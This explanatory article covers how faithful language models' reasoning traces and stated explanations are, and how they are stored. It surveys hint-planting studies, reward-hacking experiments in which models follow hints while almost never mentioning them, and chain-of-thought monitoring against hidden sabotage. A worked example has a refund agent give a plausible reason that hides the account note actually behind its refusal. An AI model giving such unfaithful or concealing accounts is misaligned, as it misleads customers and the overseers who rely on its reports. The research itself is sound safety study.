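# The risks of storing and using language models' explanations of their own reasoning

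## What models write about their reasoning and where it is stored

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with each new token depending on all the text before it. Many of these models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, and nearly all will give reasons for an answer when asked. A rationale is any text in which a model gives reasons for an answer or an action. Companies that build products on language models keep a great deal of this text, often without deciding to, and people, courts and other programs later read it as a record of why the model did what it did. How reliable it is as a record depends on how it was produced.

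### One refused refund

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers. The shop is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the model in a product or a decision, and the company that supplies the model is the provider. A customer asks for a refund for a pair of headphones and mentions that she was in hospital when they arrived. The model looks up the order and finds that the parcel arrived 34 days ago. It opens the returns policy, which allows returns within 30 days and leaves later requests to the agent's discretion. It also retrieves the note "frequent returner" from her account, and then refuses the refund.

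Before the refusal, the model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working on the task. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide to its Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. When the model uses tools, as the shop's agent does to look up the order, parts of the trace can also appear between tool calls. The model generates the trace token by token, just as it generates the answer, and the trace can influence the answer because it comes first. But the trace is only an output of the numerical operations inside the network, which take in the whole prompt, including the account note, whether or not the trace mentions the note.

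The shop will probably never see the trace, but it can get a reasoning summary, a shortened version that the provider shows instead. Anthropic uses a different model from the one the customer called to write the summary. OpenAI also uses a summariser model, which blocks harmful content as well, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Summaries often keep the first person of the original. A sample in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* begins "I think the user is looking for a clear explanation". A shop employee may therefore read "I" in a text that the refusing model did not write. Several recent Claude models also write progress updates, which are short notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When a deployer turns summaries on, Anthropic returns summaries and progress updates in the same kind of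 block, and the deployer cannot tell them apart.

The other texts are requested explanations, which are reasons that a model gives on demand, either with its answer or afterwards. The first request comes from the shop's software, which instructs the model to fill in a form so that the output can be processed. The form has one field for the decision and one labelled "reason", where the model writes "Outside 30-day return window". It would have written something there in any case, because the form has no place for "several things at once" or "unclear". If the decision field comes first, the model composes the reason after writing "refuse". The reason is then post-hoc, meaning that it was composed after the answer was settled and so played no part in producing it. Putting the reason first helps less with a model that writes a trace, because the model may already have settled the decision there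 before starting the form.

The next morning the customer writes back to ask why. The shop's software resends the earlier messages to the model with her question, and the model generates a new reply. No step retrieves a record of which facts changed the earlier decision. The model works from the transcript, as a colleague who picked up the file would, and produces the kind of explanation that usually follows such a transcript.

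The transcript often lacks even the trace. OpenAI states that its models released before GPT-5.6 do not, by default, receive the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. Anthropic also removes it for older Opus and Sonnet models and for Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5. Newer models from both companies keep it, but only while the deployer stays with a compatible model. If a shop moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the earlier reasoning is lost and the software returns no error. The second model will still answer the customer's question in the first person. The shop can't reliably avoid this loss by telling the model to include its reasoning in the reply, because some recent Claude models may refuse a request for their internal reasoning.

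### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is faithful if it names the factors that changed the answer. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. "Outside 30-day return window" is highly plausible because a manager who checks will find that the policy allows 30 days and that the parcel arrived 34 days ago.

The shop can run a counterfactual test to find out whether the reason is also faithful. It changes one fact in the input and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the shop varies the delivery date and the account note and gets these results.

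| Parcel arrived | "Frequent returner" note | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 34 days ago | present | refuses |
| 34 days ago | removed | pays |
| 20 days ago | present | refuses |
| 20 days ago | removed | pays |

The agent's decision depended on the frequent-returner note rather than the date. The agent was willing to use its discretion to accept a late return, but it refused an on-time return from a customer with the note. The reason it gave was accurate about the order but unfaithful, because it wasn't why the agent refused. Citing the note would have been faithful, but the customer would have found that much harder to accept.

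Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the shop has to test each version of the input several times and compare how often the agent refuses. Testers cannot reduce this variation on Anthropic's newer models by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls the randomness, because the software rejects any value other than the default. The test can also mislead. If the agent would refuse for the date alone and for the note alone, removing just one leaves the refusal in place, and a tester who never removes both will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The test covers only the facts that someone thought to vary, and it requires the exact original input and the same version of the model, neither of which appears in the rationale.

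Researchers use the same logic when they plant a hint in one of two otherwise identical prompts and look for any mention of it in the trace. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, reports that models did not reliably mention the hint. It also describes a 2023 experiment in which Lanham and colleagues altered the trace instead of the prompt. They cut off the end of the trace or inserted a mistake, restarted the model from the altered text, and checked whether the final answer changed. Accuracy hardly changed on easy benchmarks, even when they removed the whole trace, but it fell sharply on hard ones, most of all when the inserted mistake came early.

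Amii concludes that nobody should use reasoning traces to ensure safety, or even rely on them to debug performance problems. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, since the drop on hard tasks is evidence that the model partly relied on the trace for them. The result is less reassuring for the refund, because comparing a date with a policy is easy for a current model. On easy tasks, the model can often reach its answer without the trace, so the trace can differ from how the model reached that answer.

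### Where the text goes

The provider usually holds the first copy. When a deployer's programs call models through OpenAI's Responses API, OpenAI stores the reasoning by default, and later requests can refer to it by an identifier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the o4-mini model for a joke. The model generates 148 tokens, 128 of them reasoning, and the developer receives the joke, an identifier and an empty summary. How long a provider keeps its copy depends on the contract.

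The shop then makes its own copies. Its application logs record what it sent and what came back, and many deployers also run a monitoring tool that captures each model call so that engineers can trace faults, sometimes on another company's servers. Agents tend to keep a transcript of each session with every message and tool result, sometimes on the user's own disk, as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code does. The "reason" field goes furthest, first into the customer's record and then into a spreadsheet when a manager exports the month's refusals. The spreadsheet lists "Outside 30-day return window" next to the customer's name but omits the delivery date, the account note and the model version.

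Other copies of the rationale go back into models and help cause new decisions. Some agents have a memory, a store of notes that the software loads into later conversations, so a note such as "asks for refunds outside the window" may be part of the prompt the next time this customer writes. If she complains, a second model that handles escalations may receive the refusal and its reason as input. The shop may also train a new model on its old tickets, and that model will then learn to give the window as the reason in cases like hers.

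### Reasoning that the customer stores but cannot read

Providers used to return more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of it, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted version of the full reasoning, according to the Amazon Web Services guide *Differences in thinking across model versions*. By late 2026, the hosted models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all worked in roughly this way, and the summary had become optional. Anthropic omits it by default on its newer models, OpenAI includes it only on request, and Google returns only the final output by default, according to *Gemini thinking*.

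An encrypted reasoning block is a long string of characters containing the model's reasoning, which only the provider can decode. Anthropic and Google call it a signature, but it does more than prove where the text came from, since Anthropic's version contains a copy of the full reasoning. The customer holds the block because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task across several calls. After the shop's software looks up the order, it sends the result and the block to the provider, which decrypts the block so the model can continue from where it stopped. For customers whose contracts forbid OpenAI to retain data, the company decrypts the block in memory, never writes it to disk, and discards it after use, so only the customer stores it.

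McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, describes unexpectedly finding such a block when he opened the session logs on his machine to read the agent's reasoning. It contained a 600-character signature and no text. "Not authentic" is a harsh description of a summary, but he has a point, because ordinary customers can't see the original reasoning and so can't check Anthropic's statement that its summaries preserve the key ideas.

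The block is close to useless as an archive because the customer cannot search it, correct it or remove a name from it. Google's *Thought Signatures* instructs developers to return the block exactly as they received it, and tool-using requests to Gemini 3 models fail without it. On recent Claude models, the block also depends on everything before it in the conversation. If the shop edits an earlier message, for instance to delete the mention of the hospital, the blocks after that message no longer pass Anthropic's check and the next request may fail. With GPT-6.2 and later models, OpenAI drops the reasoning after such an edit.

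The providers give several reasons for withholding the original. Anthropic cites "preventing misuse". When OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace, and said it did not want to show users an "unaligned chain of thought". The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took competitive advantage to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning, and he was "not at all happy" with the decision. OpenAI has since become more explicit. It removes reasoning from a conversation that moves to another model family or organisation, and lists this among its "safeguards against distillation", which is the training of one model on another's output. Commercial and safety motives both support withholding the reasoning, so an outsider cannot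 easily tell how much each matters.

Deployers can avoid the encryption by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. OpenAI's open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, give the deployer the raw trace. OpenAI advises against showing it to end users because it may contain harmful material or reveal the deployer's instructions. In the refund case, a trace shown to the customer might quote the discretion rule or the note about her. The shop could read the trace when investigating a problem, but would also need to protect it.

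### Three separate questions

For each of these texts, a deployer has to decide whether it is true, whether it is sensitive and who will rely on it, and the answers vary independently. Truth covers both the facts in the text and the cause it gives for the decision. Checking "Outside 30-day return window" against the order system tests the facts but doesn't show whether they caused the refusal. Sensitivity has little to do with either. A trace that repeats the customer's hospital stay contains health information even if the stay had no effect on the refusal. The harm from relying on a sentence depends on who uses it. The same sentence does little harm in a debugging log that nobody opens, but much more if the shop uses it to justify the refusal to the customer's bank, or if the escalation model treats it as established. If the shop deletes the trace and keeps the ticket, it removes the record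 of the hospital stay, but the bank will still receive the wrong reason.

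## Planted hints and whether the reasoning mentions them

The shop's counterfactual test depended on someone suspecting the account note and thinking to remove it. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a hint in the question themselves. They then know what changed the answer and can check whether the trace mentions it. Many of the published figures on unfaithful reasoning come from this test.

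### Scoring the test

A tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, say option A. The tester then asks the same question with an added line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model answers A again, or switches to B or D, the tester excludes the question. If it switches to C, the hint probably changed the answer, and a second language model judges whether the first model's reasoning trace mentions the hint. The score is the share of answers switched to C whose traces mention the hint.

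Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions with four options each, and 40 of its answers change to the hinted option when a hint is added. If 10 of those 40 traces mention the hint, the mention rate is 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because there is no reason to expect a trace to mention a hint that made no difference.

Some of the 40 answers would have moved by chance. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models switched answers about 1–5% of the time without any hint and about 10–30% of the time with one. With a weak hint, chance could therefore explain a good part of the switches. A tester can estimate the chance switches from the answers that moved to an option nobody had hinted at:

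mention rate = M / (S − O / (n − 2))

Here S is the number of answers that moved to the hinted option, M is the number of those whose traces mention the hint, O is the number that moved to some other option, and n is the number of options per question. With four options, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If 6 answers moved to those two, about 3 moved to each by chance, and presumably about 3 moved to the hinted option by chance too. That leaves 37 switches caused by the hint, and the mention rate rises from 10/40, or 25%, to 10/37, or 27%.

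The formula assumes that a random switch is equally likely to land on any option. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows why this assumption can fail. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 science questions without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. When a hint names the correct answer, a tester will wrongly credit such recoveries to the hint. If 12 of the 40 switches in the example were recoveries, the true rate would be 10/28, or 36%.

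*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, mostly avoids the problem by using open-ended questions that the model first answers correctly and then adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. A model is very unlikely to switch from a correct answer to that particular wrong one by chance.

### From the first tests to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The pattern never appeared in the written reasoning, which gave detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

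In April 2025 Anthropic ran the test on two models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. It used six types of hint:

- a professor's opinion;
- an answer that the model had supposedly given before;
- a visual pattern marking one option;
- metadata containing an answer;
- code from a supposed grading program;
- an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

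On average across these hint types, Claude's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of more troubling hints, which included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

Traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Anthropic had suspected that models would mention hints more often if they relied more on their traces, so it trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet further on difficult maths and coding problems. The mention rate at first rose by 63% from its starting level on one set of questions and by 41% on another, but it then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

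Models mentioned hints even less often in a second training experiment. Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a planted hint. Choosing these answers is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting a flaw in how its developers score it. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned it in their reasoning traces less than 2% of the time. In one example, a model was asked which of four things increases cancer risk and was given a hint pointing to fish. It argued at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

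Anthropic acknowledges that hints and multiple-choice quizzes are unlike ordinary use, and that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without relying on their reasoning traces. The reward-hacking figure comes from models that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit hints, so it is not an estimate of the rate in deployed products.

### How far the rate depends on the setup

Both of those models are now old, and later results vary much more. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models from nine developers, using 498 questions and always hinting at a wrong answer. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 switches. Overall, 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint, without a correction for chance, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained almost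 none of the difference.

DeepSeek R1's mention rate was 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the hosted version of R1 may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of wording as acknowledgement. The hint types also ranked differently. Hints about unauthorised access had the highest rate in Young's results, at 79.4%, but in Anthropic's study R1 mentioned the group containing them less often than it mentioned hints on average. A mention rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

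The difference between these rates greatly affects what someone can infer from a stored trace. Suppose a manager at the shop thinks there is a 50% chance that the frequent-returner note decided a refusal, then finds no mention of the note in the trace. If the model mentions a decisive fact only 25% of the time, the chance that the note decided the case falls to 43%. If the model mentions it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. The shop can learn which rate applies to its own agent and customer notes only by running the test on them.

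The measured rate also depends on what counts as a mention. Young scored the switches by a second method, which searched each trace for expected phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models, and the overall rate rose to 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, this method gave 97.3%, while the main judge, which had to determine whether the trace depended on the hint, gave 53.9%. Many traces evidently referred to the professor but presented some other argument as the reason for the answer. A keyword search of stored traces would not distinguish these from traces that gave the professor's opinion as the reason.

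In a cruder keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for sources, and nobody had asked for any. Either way, a deployer that keeps the answer and discards the trace will usually lose the mention.

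Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute that omitting the hint makes a trace unfaithful. They argue that any account in ordinary language must leave things out, so the trace may be incomplete while what it does contain still affects the answer. They tested three small models, and the hint test marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. When they replaced each of those traces with three dots and asked for the answer again, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings. Where an answer changed, the trace had contributed to it despite omitting the hint.

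They also generated 128 responses per question to see whether more attempts would lead the models to mention the hint. Google's gemma-3-4b-it had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was metadata or a visual mark.

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is reasonable, but it doesn't much help someone reading a stored rationale. A product normally keeps one trace per decision, so the reader can't consult the 15 others that the model might have written. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they still consider any notable amount dangerous because people rely on traces. They had a model classify 1,000 recent research papers that used written reasoning, and 217 had main claims that depended on treating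 that reasoning as an account of how the model worked. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Asking the model afterwards

The tests so far concern what the trace leaves out. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a reason into the trace, so they knew it was there, and then asked the model to explain its answer.

The experimenters first asked the model for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the normal answers. They then started the reasoning trace with a sentence of their own and let the model continue as if it had written that sentence itself. One version gave a plausible reason for leaving Einstein out, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The other said to leave him out because he was human and the writer hated humans.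 The experimenters then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.

The experiment covered 50 such requests and three open-weight models. Each model answered every request 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each version, for a total of 45,000 answers. The experimenters asked for an explanation after each of the 30,000 answers with an insertion. The first two columns of figures show how often the expected name or item stayed in the list, and the last two show how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

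| Model | Item kept, hateful reason | Item kept, plausible reason | Reason given, hateful | Reason given, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an insertion, all three models included the item more than 99% of the time, so the inserted sentence clearly changed the answers. This is good evidence that a trace can affect a model's answer. But when asked to explain their answers, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These explanations were plausible enough to satisfy a reader who had not seen the trace.

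The low rates partly reflect how Hao and colleagues measured them. They counted an explanation only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so vaguer acknowledgements did not count. Their sample counts also imply that they asked why the item was missing even when the model had kept it. Among only the lists that left the item out, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63%, while its rate for hateful reasons would barely change, reaching at most 7%.

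Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason about four times as often as the hateful one, although both had led it to remove the item from almost every list. A requested explanation may therefore be least reliable when the real reason is one nobody would want to put in writing. In the refund case, the agent's stored explanation would be more likely to cite the return window than the note about the customer.

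The experimenters also examined Qwen3-8B's internal activity while it generated these explanations and found activity resembling the pattern they associate with flattery, with a correlation of up to 0.56. This is consistent with the model producing explanations a listener would accept, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive. Inaccurate explanations also occur without any planted text. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled looking up a rough total in a table. When asked for its method, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, as a school textbook would.

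### When the model has to write its reasoning down

METR repeated Anthropic's test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same results within the margin of error. In its reply, METR does not dispute the figures, but it objects to the conclusion that traces are a poor guide to what models do.

METR treats the trace as a scratchpad. A model can do only a limited amount of work in producing a single token, so for longer work it must write down intermediate results to use when producing later tokens. When a hint states the answer, the model can copy the answer without mentioning the hint. Failure to mention an easy hint is therefore weak evidence about tasks that the model cannot complete without its trace. METR expects many of the most dangerous behaviours, such as planning covert sabotage, to require the trace.

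To test this, METR wrote 131 hints of varying difficulty. One was a software change record that set the expected answer to the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002, so the model had to work out the phrase's length to use the hint. METR then measured which hints each model could solve without written reasoning. Every model did this for the three hints that METR had taken from Anthropic's test. METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, which made a lucky correct answer very unlikely.

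When a model had to reason in writing to use the hint, that reasoning almost always appeared in the trace. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three possible cases where the trace neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps for using it. This also explains why Anthropic found fewer mentions on harder questions. Anthropic made the questions harder but left the hints just as easy to copy, whereas METR made the hints themselves harder.

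METR also tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could detect that a model had used a hint even when the trace did not mention it. o3 saw the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the hint. It identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a hint and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that had not. Detection stayed at about 99% for the easiest hints. Professional testers spent 119 hours on prompts meant to defeat the detector or keep the hint out of the trace, but no run escaped detection. An unfaithful trace can therefore still let an attentive reader notice that something is wrong, so incident investigators have reason to want it.

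METR's result for difficult hints relies on a looser definition of faithfulness than most readers of a record would use. METR counted a trace as faithful if it mentioned the hint or showed every major step. In one of its examples, the model claims to have seen the calculation in a dream and then carries it out correctly. This trace counts as faithful because it includes all the steps, even though it is wrong about where they came from. Under the stricter definition, which requires the trace to acknowledge the hint, the models were unreliable even on difficult hints.

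The detector would also raise many false alarms in a large archive. If a hidden factor decided 100 of 10,000 stored cases, a detector with these rates would flag about 99 of them and 376 unaffected cases, so roughly four in five flags would be wrong. METR's conditions also made detection easier, because its prompts pushed the models to use the hints and left unusual marks in the traces.

METR limits the argument to complex behaviour. It accepts that when a model does something simple, such as taking a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, the trace may contain no sign of it. Refusing a refund because of an account note is equally simple. Many of the decisions for which companies store rationales are probably closer to these examples than to a sabotage plan, so METR's strongest result does not cover them.

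### Hints that arrive through a tool

In nearly all of these experiments, the hint was in the message to the model. The shop's agent instead found the account note by calling a tool, and that difference matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in August 2026, including the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's preference. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. It either stated the preference or consisted of raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

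Gema and colleagues then counted how many of the answers that followed the preference had traces stating a decision to adapt to it, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the preference. Traces from all 15 models stated this decision less often when the text came from a tool than when it came in a message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. When raw material came through a tool, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the lower of its two reasoning settings, followed the preference without recording the decision in about a quarter of all scored cases.

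They also tried a detector, as METR had, but got much weaker results. GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving it the trace along with the input and answer raised the score by at most 0.019 when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. The trace looks odd when a model gives the right answer to a maths problem it cannot solve, but an opinion that happens to suit the user looks like any other opinion, and the shop's refusal looks just as ordinary.

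Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it had shaped the answer. The gap between messages and tools narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models more often followed preferences in the user's message without recording the decision. An instruction to "cite everything that influenced the decision" may therefore give the shop longer traces that are no more reliable about the account note.

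None of these experiments measures how often a stored rationale from an ordinary product is wrong. Testers choose hints that are likely to work and discard the cases in which they don't, so the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not the share of its everyday traces that are trustworthy. Prediction tests, which measure whether an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers, don't use planted hints. The current hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are harder still to assess, because researchers without special access receive at most a summary of the trace. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, they cannot tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

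## Whether explanations predict what a model does next

A language model assesses two patients whose records differ only in age, and it predicts heart disease for one but not the other. Age evidently influenced the answer. A reader could have anticipated a different answer for the second patient if the model's explanation for the first had mentioned age, but would have expected the same answer if it had mentioned only chest pain.

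*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a prediction test. Newer models increasingly ignore planted hints, so testers have few switched answers to score. Under the new test, an explanation is faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions. The results are the strongest evidence so far in favour of requested explanations.

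### Predicting the second answer

Mayne and colleagues drew 7,000 pairs of questions from seven public datasets. Six are tables about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. For the tables, a template turned each row into a short description, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about it and explained its answer. The second question in each pair came from another row of the same table that differed in at most two features. Using existing rows avoids the impossible cases that arise when software changes one fact at a time, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

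A second model, the predictor, saw the first question, the first model's answer and the second question, and predicted how the first model would answer the second question. It then made another prediction with the explanation in view. Mayne and colleagues averaged the accuracy of five predictors and calculated what they call the normalized simulatability gain (simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's answers):

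gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and 0 means they made no difference. A negative gain means the predictors would have done better without them.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. They therefore made about a third fewer errors (34.7%) when they had the explanations.

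The gain was positive for all 18 models, ranging from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, both small models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28.4%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no such trend among the hosted models. Letting GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer made little difference.

For the Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues also tested giving the predictors the full reasoning trace instead of the explanation. The traces helped less than the explanations, perhaps because they were longer (722 words on average, against 135) and the predictors had trouble finding the relevant parts. A deployer that keeps only the short explanation may be keeping the more useful text for predicting behaviour, although the hint tests showed that a trace can reveal influences the answer leaves out.

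### How much the reader already knows

Earlier results were less favourable. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people found explanations very convincing, but there was no correlation between how convincing the explanations were and how well they supported predictions. The paper also raises the objection that observers in all such tests may predict from their general knowledge rather than from the explanation. The newer test partly answers this objection because its first round measures how well the predictors do without help.

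The size of the gain still depends on the predictor. The three weaker predictors improved by about 11 to 12 percentage points when they saw explanations, and the two stronger ones by about 5. The stronger predictors had fewer errors to correct, but explanations also removed a smaller share of those errors, just under a quarter compared with about a third for the weaker ones. Part of the improvement came from predicting less often that the answer would change when it stayed the same. Explanations roughly halved that error for the weaker predictors.

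Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using general-knowledge questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They altered the questions and asked two judge models to predict how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 would answer. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning. People also predicted GPT-4's answers better with explanations, which matters because most of the evidence comes from models reading other models' explanations.

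### Explanations written by another model

An explanation might help predict what a model does next just because it sounds sensible, even if it has no connection to the model's decision. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The table shows the gain from the original and replacement explanations, averaged over three models per family.

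| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both answered that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. A second question described an employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's answer to it when they read GPT-5.2's explanation, and all five got it wrong when they read Claude's.

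Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models know something about their own decision-making that an outsider doesn't. Access to the reasoning trace could explain part of the advantage, but the Gemma models write no trace and still had a small one. The models may also have learned facts about their own habits in training, which would help prediction even if they didn't inspect the particular decision.

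For someone reading a stored rationale, the last column of the table matters more than the difference. Explanations from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the gain, although those models took no part in the decision and had no access to what happened inside the model that made it. Most of the predictive value therefore seems to come from things that any capable model would write about such a patient or employee. If the shop in the refund example asked an unrelated model to explain the refusal, the explanation might be nearly as good for predicting other refusals, but nobody would accept it as a record of why the agent refused this refund.

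### When every predictor is wrong

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that 5–15% of explanations were "egregiously misleading". In their summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues define these as explanations that lead all five predictors to predict wrongly. The rate was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 15% figure is for Qwen 3 0.6B, which few companies would use to make decisions about customers.

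In one of the car dilemmas, continuing straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it abandoned that principle and swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. A reader who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

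The published rate may overstate or understate how many explanations are unfaithful. It includes any case where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some models also answer inconsistently, so no explanation could make their answers fully predictable. But the rate leaves out explanations that misled only four of the five predictors. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were wrong about 18% of the time with explanations, and unanimous errors account for less than half of that. The test covers only a limited set of similar questions, so an explanation that passes might fail on others.

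Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models hide socially sensitive reasons. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead all the predictors when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. They conclude that the failures mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how the relevant facts combine. Their results also give some reason for caution. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its prediction when race and marital status changed, although its explanation had mentioned neither. The average gain was only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, against 42.8% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so the predictors would have done better without that model's explanations. In a separate test on questions about social stereotypes, the gains for two models were 2.9% and 9.4%.

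### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

A more direct check is to compare the parts of the input that influenced the answer with the parts that influenced the explanation. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and common sense, then explained each answer five times.

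For each question, the experimenters generated 500 versions with different words masked and scored every word by how masking changed the probability of the model's original answer. They then scored the words again by their effect on the probability of the explanation and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22, depending on the model and dataset. It also varied widely between explanations of the same answer. On one set of common-sense questions, the larger model's worst explanation out of five averaged 0.05 and its best averaged 0.32. A product could store any of the five. Human readers would not notice the problem, since three annotators gave a sample of the explanations an average plausibility score of 2.92 out of 3.

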